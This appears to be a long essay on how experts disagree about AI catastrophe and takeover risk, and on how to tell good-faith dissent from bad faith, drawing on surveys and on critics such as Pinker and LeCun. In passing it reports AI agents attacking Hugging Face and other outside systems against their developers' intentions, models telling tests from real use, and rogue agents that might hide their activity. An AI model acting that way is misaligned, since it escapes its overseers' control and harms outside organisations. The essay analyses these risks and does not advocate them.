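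The incidents' implications for the future are much less certain. Futrelle quotes Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation, as writing that the Hugging Face attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra had studied the records, so her judgement is informed, but there is no scale for measuring how close an incident comes to a takeover. A reader could accept every fact in the investigation and still think the rest of the way would be far harder.

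*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, is more reassuring. It describes growing evidence that AI has some of the abilities needed to undermine human control, but calls those abilities insufficient for a loss of control, in which people could not easily regain command of a system. This assessment comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, whose evidence ends before December 2025, so it does not account for the attacks of the following summer.

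### Whether AI could cause a catastrophe

The claim that future AI systems could cause catastrophe is weak, because hardly anyone can prove that a future machine will never do something terrible. It is interesting only if the chance is large enough to deserve attention.

Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions for loss of control. AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and access to places where using it would do great damage. Experts disagree about all three. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. They would have been well placed to find a consensus if one existed, but they describe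 opinion on the likelihood of loss of control as varying "greatly".

Experts agree more widely that the possibility deserves study. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". Because these figures add up to 120%, at least about a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, just as a doctor may think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of a new virus and still want virologists to work on it.

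Field's respondents fell roughly into two camps. One saw AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and the other saw advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. The first camp tended to know less about AI safety research. Only 21% of all respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying switched on and gaining control would be useful to systems with very different goals. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

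The evidence for that is thin. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Concern may also lead to familiarity, because people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Field had some participants read short texts on AI's dangers, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and their opinions barely changed. Short texts are a weak test, but the result does not support Yampolskiy's hope that reading the best work on AI risk will persuade intelligent sceptics.

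Forecasts of catastrophe depend on what counts as one. In late 2025 Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments carried on as usual. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy, so a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify. The experts also saw one another's answers between rounds and could revise their own, which helps clear up misunderstandings but makes their final answers less independent.

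Campaigners sometimes claim more agreement than this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, asserts "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that people should address. It partly relies on a survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, while the other 62% gave a lower one. Field's 77% would have been better support, though it comes from a small sample and concerns only whether researchers should worry.

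### How likely experts think it is

The most quoted estimate comes from the survey by Grace and colleagues, the third in a series that the research group AI Impacts began in 2016. They received answers from 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences. They asked 1,321 of them for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

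The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent estimates, from a survey of the panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026, just before the summer's incidents came to light. It asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI is no more than a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if it matches or surpasses the best humans by then. The estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08% and 1% in the same two scenarios. These very low near-term estimates fit The Philadelphia Inquirer's statement that most experts see no support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, but the estimates for 2100 do not fit the view that the danger can be ignored for the rest of the century. The institute's summary gives no sample size, response rate or spread.

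The surveys measured such different things that their figures should not be averaged:

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers, from a survey that about 14% of those invited completed | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 experts, about 10% of those invited | Whether catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" | 43% agreed |
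| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 experts | A catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030, starting at a million deaths or $100 billion | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May to June 2026 | The institute's expert panel | AI killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |

Low response rates can bias survey results. About 20,000 researchers were invited to take the AI Impacts survey, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, declined because he thought many of the questions took the danger for granted. If others refused for the same reason, the published figures are too high. Dietterich was later a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, so he did not refuse for lack of interest in the subject.

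Survey results can depend more on who is asked than on anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked nearly the same question of people attending an event on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was around 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median. People who attend such an event are not a random sample, and the same may be true, to a lesser degree, of researchers who agree to fill in a long questionnaire about the risk.

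The wording of a question also affects experts' forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. The forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. If such a small change in wording can move an estimate by almost 70 years, the difference between a 5% and an 8% chance of extinction deserves little weight.

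People who ask a chatbot may wrongly conclude that the matter is settled. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human experts gave. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including published polls, so their answers should not be counted as 241 independent opinions.

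Past accuracy cannot show which experts to trust either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate prediction. The two groups differed about tenfold on the risk from AI, according to Kauk. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared their forecasts on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had been equally accurate overall. Accuracy on three-year forecasts may also be a poor guide to accuracy on eighty-year ones.

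### Why 5% is not like 97%

AI researchers lack a consensus on extinction risk because their estimates range from 0% to 70%, not because the median estimate is only 5%. If every researcher had answered 5%, they would have agreed completely, and anyone who insisted on zero would have been contradicting a consensus. The median is an estimate of how likely extinction is, not the share of experts who accept the risk, so the gap between it and the 97% of climate papers that accept a finding does not show that experts reject AI risk.

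The same figures also conflict with a flat statement that there is no risk. Half the researchers gave a figure of 5% or more, and few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing. Telling the public that experts see no danger therefore misreports their views. A sceptic who has read the arguments and thinks the chance is practically zero disagrees with most of the experts surveyed, though some of them hold the same view.

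This also limits what people who warn about AI can claim. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is far above the panel's median, and Irving's 50% is even further above the median in the AI Impacts survey. Many researchers gave high numbers, so neither estimate is absurd, but someone who finds them too high is not rejecting an established fact.

### Why the evidence cannot settle what to do

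Experts agree even less about whether a given law or pause is needed. Grace and colleagues found disagreement over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Field asked whether AI that outperforms humans should be built never, eventually, soon or as fast as possible, and found little consensus between or within professions. Agreement was clearest on the modest proposal to give research on reducing AI's risks more priority, which most researchers in the AI Impacts survey supported.

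More evidence would narrow this disagreement but not end it, because people who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about what matters. Two legislators might both accept a 5% chance of catastrophe this century and believe a ten-year pause would halve it. One opposes the pause because it would delay medical treatments that could save people alive now. The other supports it because extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing.

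People can also expect AI to be good on the whole and still fear it. In the institute's spring survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. In the AI Impacts survey, 68.3% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction. AI researchers have no special authority to decide for everyone else whether a probable benefit justifies accepting the risk of an unlikely disaster.

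Values also affect how much evidence to demand before acting. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the harm that follows from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. A government that pauses AI research because of a false alarm loses the benefits of that research, while one that ignores a real danger may lose much more. Bengio and colleagues call this choice an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may lock in ineffective rules, while waiting for firm data may leave people unprotected. Their report deliberately recommends no particular policy.

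### How far the climate comparison holds

In the blog post *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Isabel Dahlgren finds many similarities between the debates over AI risk and climate change, including fears of a point of no return and commercial interests that conflict with the public's. Dahlgren also names the most important difference, that scientists understand the effects of advanced AI less well than those of greenhouse gases. Climate models are based on the known physics of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and modellers can check them against more than a century of temperature records. Forecasts about superintelligence have no such basis, as Baum noted in 2018. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for estimating the probability, so experts combine guesses about future technology, politics and human error in different ways.

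This difference is a good reason not to call AI extinction risk settled science, but it doesn't justify complacency, because a technology isn't safer for being poorly understood. Waiting for conclusive proof would also be riskier than it was with climate change. Warming is gradual, so scientists could confirm its cause while most of the damage was still avoidable. Conclusive proof that AI can cause human extinction would come only with the extinction itself, too late to prevent it.

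Less conclusive evidence may appear earlier, and much depends on whether it comes in time to act on. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing 100 billion dollars by 2050. Some panellists expected such warnings to lead to protective rules before anything worse happened. Cotra is less hopeful, because future groups of rogue agents could hide their activity better and companies could cover up the problem. Testing may also become less informative, because Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release. If Cotra is right, demanding clear proof before any regulation is much riskier than it sounds.

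On the evidence of late 2026, the five claims divide as follows:

| Claim | What someone can now be said to deny | What people can still only dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI is highly capable and improving | That AI can do difficult intellectual work and has improved quickly up to 2026 | How long progress will continue, and whether current methods lead to superintelligence |
| AI systems have already acted against their developers' intentions | That AI agents attacked Hugging Face and other outside systems | How much of this was defiance, and what it implies about a future takeover |
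| Future systems could cause catastrophe | That many experts take the possibility seriously | Whether the routes to catastrophe are realistic |
| The chance of that is high | Nothing about the probability itself | Every estimate, including those close to zero |
| A given law or pause is needed | Nothing, beyond plain facts about what a law contains | Whether its benefits justify its costs |

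## Telling good-faith dissent from bad faith

People who dispute an open question are not deniers in the Hoofnagles' sense, but they can still argue in bad faith, as the cigarette makers did in 1954. Good-faith dissent is sincere disagreement with a prevailing view by someone who remains open to criticism and evidence. Outsiders can observe what standard of evidence a critic demands and what the critic does when a prediction fails, but not whether the critic is sincere.

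### How sincere people reach opposite policies

Because of inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, people should demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, borrow an example from the philosopher Richard Rudner. A company should be very sure before it accepts that a new drug has no serious side effects, but it can accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound on much less evidence, because a faulty buckle would do little harm.

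The same reasoning gives a rule for precautions. Suppose a precaution costs C and would avert a loss L that otherwise has probability p. Taking the precaution costs C whatever happens, and doing without it costs p × L on average, so the precaution is worth taking when p is greater than C/L.

If a precaution costs 1 (C) and would prevent a loss of 50 (L), it is worth taking when the chance of the loss is above 2%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% expects to lose 0.5 by doing nothing, which is less than the precaution costs, and so opposes it. Someone who puts the chance at 10% expects to lose 5 and supports it. The two may have read the same papers and want the same things for the world.

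The threshold also moves with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Cost | Loss averted | Act if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| The precaution halves the chance of the loss | 1 | 25 on average | 4% |
| The precaution costs ten times as much | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| The loss includes future generations | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The person who says 1% would take the precaution in the last case, and the person who says 10% would refuse the expensive one. A vote against an AI bill is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the voter thinks AI is. The rule is also limited because it puts money and lives on one scale and uses only average results, so someone who especially dreads irreversible disasters might reasonably act even when the risk is below the threshold.

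Some critics think estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster, are worthless. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks people who find the question too complicated to think through and make up a number instead. Harford has a point about anyone who treats 10% as a measurement. But legislators still have to vote, and those who reject the precaution in the original case are acting as if the chance were below 2%, whether or not they name a figure.

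### Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions

In 2007 the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank opposed to regulation, offered scientists $10,000 for results that contradicted the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Biddle and Leuschner think something was wrong with this offer, but not because it rewarded a particular result or had a political or financial motive. Scientists often set out to get a particular result because established theory tells them what to expect, and a wish for money or fame can help science by spreading researchers over more lines of inquiry. Dissent would be suspect if the dissenters had no interest in the truth, but outsiders can rarely prove that, and some climate sceptics believe what they say.

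Biddle and Leuschner therefore leave motives out. They argue that dissent from a hypothesis harms the growth of knowledge when it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research breaks an established standard of the field.
3. The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
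4. Those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

A producer risk is the harm a company suffers if people wrongly accept a claim that its product is dangerous, and a public risk is the harm everyone else suffers if people wrongly reject the claim.

Their main example of a broken standard is research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Among studies of low doses, 90% of those funded by government found a link with ill effects, and none of those funded by industry did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen, although bisphenol A is suspected of doing harm because it resembles oestrogen. Toxicologists have an explicit rule that test animals should be sensitive to the kind of substance being tested. An AI developer would be doing much the same as those industry studies if it declared a model safe because of tests that it knew the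 model could recognise as tests.

Biddle and Leuschner also describe how bad dissent can hold back a field. In 1998 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published the "hockey stick" graph, which shows a sharp rise in northern temperatures in the twentieth century. In 2003 Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, said that bad data had produced the graph, but they had used an incorrect version of the data. In 2005 they blamed the statistical method instead, and climate scientists soon answered that criticism too. But in June 2005 Congressman Joe Barton, relying on press coverage of the criticisms, demanded Mann's computer code and details of his funding sources and research history. Mann lost a great deal of time and had to hire lawyers. The National Academy of Sciences later supported the graph with high confidence for the past 400 years and with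 less confidence before that.

Attacks of this kind may also make other scientists timid. Biddle and Leuschner cite evidence that the climate panel's reports had consistently underestimated emissions and sea level rise, and some scientists said they softened their claims to avoid attack. Biddle and Leuschner admit it is difficult to prove that fear caused the underestimates. In Mann's case, much of the damage came from a congressman's letters, which he could have sent without any dissenting paper to cite.

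The four conditions apply to little of the AI debate. The second concerns research, and much public scepticism about an AI takeover appears in essays that report none. Forecasters also have no standard method for estimating the chance of extinction, so a sceptic can't violate one.

### The objections, and the silencing of useful critics

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann criticised this approach in their 2018 book *The Fight Against Doubt*. Boaz Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021) sets out their objections to the conditions about producers. Denying that HIV causes AIDS and questioning childhood vaccines are among the clearest cases of harmful dissent, but both go against the financial interests of drug companies, so they do not favour producers at the public's expense. Even climate dissent hurts some producers, since renewable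 energy companies gain when people accept the science. Miller points out that such cases do not strictly refute Biddle and Leuschner, who never said that all harmful dissent meets their conditions. Still, a test that misses HIV denial is not much use for identifying harmful dissent.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann also object to the condition about standards, because scientists often disagree about whether anyone has broken one. For example, one group may discard as noise the very pattern another group is looking for. They also doubt that identifying harmful dissent would help much, since someone would still have to decide whether to ban it, rebut it or discredit the people behind it, and they find none of these promising. They would rather make scientific institutions more trustworthy, for example by dealing with misconduct and commercial influence, so that fewer people are persuaded by bad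 dissent. Elliott, in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*, replies that this takes years, while journalists and officials must decide now whom to believe.

A more serious worry is that policing dissent silences useful critics. Elliott describes what some scholars call "manufactured consensus", where people claim scientific agreement although reasonable experts still object. Reporting on the origins of Covid may be an example. Some commentators say that journalists were so intent on reporting a consensus that they overlooked its weaknesses. Elliott suspects that these journalists were overcorrecting after earlier criticism for giving climate sceptics too much space.

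AI researchers are often the people best able to find a flaw in an argument about AI systems, and Yampolskiy proposes "intervention approaches" to reduce scepticism among them. A young researcher who notices a weak step in the case for AI takeover may keep quiet if colleagues treat doubt as a condition to be cured. The word "alarmist" can also silence a researcher who has noticed something frightening.

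Anna Leuschner accepts that people may wrongly disqualify honest dissent, but in *Is it appropriate to 'target' inappropriate dissent?* (Leuschner, 2018) she argues that someone still has to reveal when dissent is manufactured, because otherwise nobody can protect scientific and public discussion from it. Revealing that dissent is manufactured is much milder than banning it. When a journalist names a study's hidden sponsor, the researcher remains free to defend the result, and readers know more than they did. Her argument covers only manufactured dissent, so an accuser first needs evidence that the dissent was manufactured.

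### Miller's three conditions

Miller keeps the aim of Biddle and Leuschner's account but replaces their conditions. He would call dissent inappropriate if it fails any one of these:

- **Political legitimacy:** a politically legitimate process produced the dissent and, if a government has acted on it, led to that decision. Miller suggests that such a process might forbid massive lobbying and would give the people affected a say.
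- **Fairness:** if people accepted the dissent, the resulting risks, harms and benefits would fall fairly on different groups.
- **Workable standards of evidence:** the standard allows researchers to learn something, and nobody has chosen it knowing that it will probably rule out an unwelcome result.

The last condition leaves room for judgement. Scientists usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Miller says a limit of 6% would have worked too, but one of 45% would let through far too many flukes. As an example of a rigged standard, he describes an industry researcher who in 2001 fed ladybirds maize that carried a toxin against rootworms. After eight days almost all the ladybirds were dead. In the next experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the maize safe.

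The conditions give different results for cigarette makers, for an unpaid academic who doubts that AI will take over, and for a lobby that demands proof in order to defeat an AI bill:

| | Cigarette makers | Unpaid academic | Lobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political legitimacy | Fail: lawyers helped choose the research and the companies hid what they knew | Passes: argues openly, with no hidden backer | Fails if it hides its backers or overwhelms other voices |
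| Fairness | Fail: smokers became ill while the companies profited | Unclear: everyone would bear the cost of a mistake | Probably fails: companies save money and the public bears the risk |
| Workable standards | Fail: Philip Morris's rule would have dismissed many real hazards | Passes if some obtainable evidence would change the academic's mind | Fails if only a catastrophe would count as proof |

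Applying the fairness standard to the academic exposes a weakness in the account. If the academic is wrong and governments relax, billions of people could suffer for a mistake that AI companies had profited from. That might make the doubt unfair by Miller's standard, although the academic has done nothing wrong. In reply to a similar objection, Miller argues that research itself involves value judgements, so bad ones spoil its results. This is persuasive about the ladybirds but much less so about a forecast, because the chance of a takeover does not depend on who would suffer from it.

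Miller has a further test for cases where each side thinks the other's policy is the dangerous one. Some HIV deniers, for example, believed that the treatments caused AIDS symptoms, so they thought doctors were imposing an unfair risk. In such cases Miller would trust a consensus if knowledge is the best explanation for it. That requires researchers to share basic assumptions, have evidence from varied methods, and come from different backgrounds and employers. The consensus that HIV causes AIDS meets these conditions. On AI takeover, experts' estimates are far apart, and Field's two camps did not even agree on whether AI is a tool or an agent. There is no consensus to test, so the academic is taking one side of an open question.

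The lobby is easier to judge, mainly because of the condition on evidence. A journalist can ask it what finding, short of a disaster, would persuade it to accept the bill, and whether it supports the reporting rules that might produce such a finding. The condition on legitimacy is harder to apply. If massive lobbying is enough to fail it, the super PACs on both sides of the 2026 elections fail, including those that want stricter AI laws. A lobby that fails every condition may still be right that a particular bill is badly written. Miller agrees with de Melo-Martín and Intemann that attacking inappropriate dissent is not always wise, and he offers his conditions partly to help people decide which scientists to trust.

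### Signs that a critic is arguing in good faith

Another philosopher, Helen Longino, judges dissenters by whether they respond to criticism. Miller objects that somebody has to decide whether they have responded, and when the rest of the field may stop listening. That is a good reason to look for behaviour that people on both sides can check. There are at least four signs:

- **Dated predictions.** The critic says what will happen and by when, so that others can find out who was right.
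- **Correction after failure.** When a prediction fails, the critic says so and explains what has changed in the argument.
- **Disclosed interests.** The critic names employers, funders and investments that could bias the conclusion.
- **Answers to the strongest opposing argument.** The critic replies to the best-informed opponent, in terms that the opponent would recognise.

These signs apply equally to people who warn about AI. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, revisits a March 2025 article that gave a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board) by 2030. Todd had made numerical forecasts of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026, and reports that they were too low. This is a real correction, but faster progress strengthens the original article's case, so it is weaker evidence of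 good faith than a correction that undermined the author's own case would be.

Nardo (2026) describes a more mixed record in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. Before Daniel Kokotajlo worked on *AI 2027*, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, with forecasts for each year up to 2026. The technical forecasts held up, but most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. Kokotajlo has reviewed the forecasts publicly. His technical success is a reason to take his views on AI capability seriously. It is weaker evidence about whether governments would fail to stop a dangerous system, because that is the kind of question he got wrong.

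Correcting a falsehood that would help one's own side is also a sign of good faith. Marcus thinks Coxon's talk of extinction within five years is absurd, but before saying so he defended Coxon against online attacks. He pointed out that Coxon, whom the attacks had called an entry-level employee, had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI, and that nobody had produced real evidence that he was a Democratic operative.

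None of these signs is conclusive. A paid advocate can disclose the payment and make safe predictions, and an honest person may dislike forecasting or be too busy to answer critics. The signs are most useful over months or years, because a single article rarely shows how its author reacts to being wrong.

### Opponents who worked together and still disagreed

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested what happens when people who disagree about AI risk seriously try to understand one another. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work on a shared problem instead of trying to win an argument. The institute's full report describes the project as a follow-up to the 2022 tournament of specialists and superforecasters.

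The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a discussion among 22 participants in two groups. The "concerned" group, all specialists, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The "sceptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants discussed their reasons and looked for "cruxes", questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds about 2100.

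Neither group moved substantially towards the other. On their own estimates, even one of the best cruxes they found would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty. The groups were much closer on the chance of a wider range of severe harms, including a collapse in human well-being, over the next thousand years. The sceptics put it at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Part of that agreement comes from the wider definition of harm, but the agreement also suggests that the groups differed a good deal about how soon AI might do such damage.

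This is a small study of people the institute chose because they disagreed, and it took place three years before the Hugging Face attack. Still, volunteers on both sides heard the other side's case at length and mostly kept their views, which counts against the suspicion that anyone who hears the case for AI risk and is unmoved must be a denialist. When the evidence about a risk is indirect, keeping one's view after hearing a good argument against it does little to show bad faith.

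With a threshold of 2%, the two groups would vote differently on the precaution in the original example, but they could agree on a cheaper one. At the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, a precaution is worth taking if the loss it averts is more than about 830 times its cost. A modest reporting requirement might meet that standard, while a long pause in research would have to prevent an enormous loss.

Rosenberg (2025) published the work in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Later that year, *Why They Disagree* (2025) used software to extract the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast about extinction, jobs and human relationships. Like the institute, it found that the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts, their ideas about cause and effect, and what they meant by intelligence and control. Moral conflict played a smaller part. But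 it covers only what the guests said on the podcast, and they were not asked to reconsider, so it cannot show whether a better method would have brought them closer.

### Yann LeCun

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both became prominent for warning about AI. In 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous". He argues that enlarging language models will not produce human-level intelligence, because they do not understand the physical world and cannot plan well. He also thinks that intelligence does not give a system a drive to dominate, and that engineers can build limits into the objectives of future systems.

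Yann LeCun does well on answering opponents. In June 2023 he debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto, and he had already published an outline of the kind of system he would build instead. His interests are public, but they have supported some of his views and conflicted with others. While he worked at Meta, his doubts about language models conflicted with the company's heavy spending on them, although his doubts about danger suited it. He left at the end of 2025 to start a company based on his alternative, so he now has a financial reason to call language models a dead end.

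Yann LeCun's predictions are a weaker point. In January 2022 he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained only on text, even "GPT-5000", would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by the following year. He can still argue that they repeat descriptions without understanding them, but then he needs to say what a machine would have to do to prove him wrong. He also signed a letter to President Biden that falsely declared the "black box" problem solved. That is evidence that he was careless with facts in a policy dispute, but not that his argument about intelligence is insincere.

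### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who think nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, set out their wider view in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took decades to do so because firms had to reorganise their work around them. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they think people can use that time to improve audits, monitoring and other controls. They prefer policies that build resilience, such as better protection for computer networks, to restrictions on who may build advanced AI.

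This is a disagreement about the route to catastrophe, with reasons that others can examine. Narayanan and Kapoor also answer their strongest opponents. In late 2025 they and several *AI 2027* authors published a joint list of points of agreement. One was that a very strong general AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use soon. Someone trying to make a settled question look open would have little reason to state the conditions under which their own thesis fails.

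The thesis that AI is a normal technology separates what AI can do from how fast people adopt it, so no test score can refute it by itself. To be testable, it has to specify a rate of adoption that would be too fast for a normal technology. The Hugging Face attack in 2026 showed that a leading company's controls had failed, which is a problem for anyone who relies on controls. But it also showed why outside organisations need better defences, as Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended.

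### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs at *Astral Codex Ten* and co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Alexander was angry that Pinker had called fears of human extinction from AI preposterous. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He suggested that any bet between them should rest on verifiable predictions instead of an audience's vote. He apologised for any unintended offence and praised Alexander's integrity. But he stood by his view that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", and said that attacking an idea was different from attacking a person.

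In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agrees that live debates are bad for finding the truth, then tells Pinker, "I think your public writing on this topic has been dishonorable." He accuses Pinker of making or passing on personal attacks, including the claim that people fear AI only because they are male. Pinker says the accusation puzzled him. If Pinker did spread such remarks, he was attacking people's motives, which does nothing to show that AI is safe. Alexander writes that he would enjoy watching Pinker squirm, but neither man's temper is much of a guide to whether he would change his mind.

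Pinker's main argument is that people who fear extinction mistake intelligence for a single quantity that rises from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks every mind or machine is "good at solving some problems but not others" and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He also questions whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, a topic of his interview in Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*.

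Alexander answers that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He argues that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He adds that mental abilities tend to rise together in people, in rats and across animal species, and that the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets.

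Each of them is strongest on the points the other has addressed least. Proving that a machine cannot know everything does not rule out danger, since it would only have to outdo the people defending a power grid or a laboratory. But a model that is better at everything done on a screen may still need factories and slow experiments before it can act on the physical world, and the correlation between skill at translation and skill at writing sonnets is not evidence of how long those would take.

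Pinker's expectations about AI capability have held up badly. By Alexander's account, he doubted in 2019 that AI would become much more intelligent. In a 2022 discussion that included the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he guessed that larger models would keep failing at questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. GPT-4 could answer that question. Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker's side was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and his own side by its abilities. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". According to the METR figures that Bregman cites, the length of task an AI could complete doubled roughly every five months between 2022 and 2026. An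 unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

These mistakes were common. Todd found that superforecasters and AI experts had also expected slower progress over the previous 18 months, and being wrong along with most of the experts is not a sign of bad faith. The three failures also don't refute Pinker's general point that every mechanism has limits. But he now has less reason to be confident about where those limits lie, and in a good-faith reply to Alexander, he would say how far the failures had changed his view.

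Pinker returned to the argument in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He quotes the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI covers the prairies with factories and solar panels, releases biological weapons and sends drones to kill the survivors. He notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. He adds that 2027, the scenario's "modal (most likely) year", was about six weeks away, and that the median forecasts behind it were "mercifully" somewhat later.

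The criticism has some force, because a story with that many details is much less likely than the general claim that AI could kill everyone, and readers tend to forget this. But Pinker treats two dates as one. AI 2027 gave 2027 as the most likely year for the arrival of AI that could do the work of an AI laboratory's staff. In the passage he quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030. A "most likely year" is also easy to misread. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, and 10% in each of the next two years. The most likely year is 2027, yet the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the event will not happen then, and the median is 2030. If 2027 passes without AI of the kind forecast, that will be some evidence against the forecast, but it won't refute it.

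*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice, quotes Pinker's description of Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points". Pinker's complaint is the same as Harford's, and it applies just as well to a confident feeling that the risk is tiny. Robbins's narrator also says that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. This is nearly right, but by the satire's own account Alexander would accept a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if safety research fell short.

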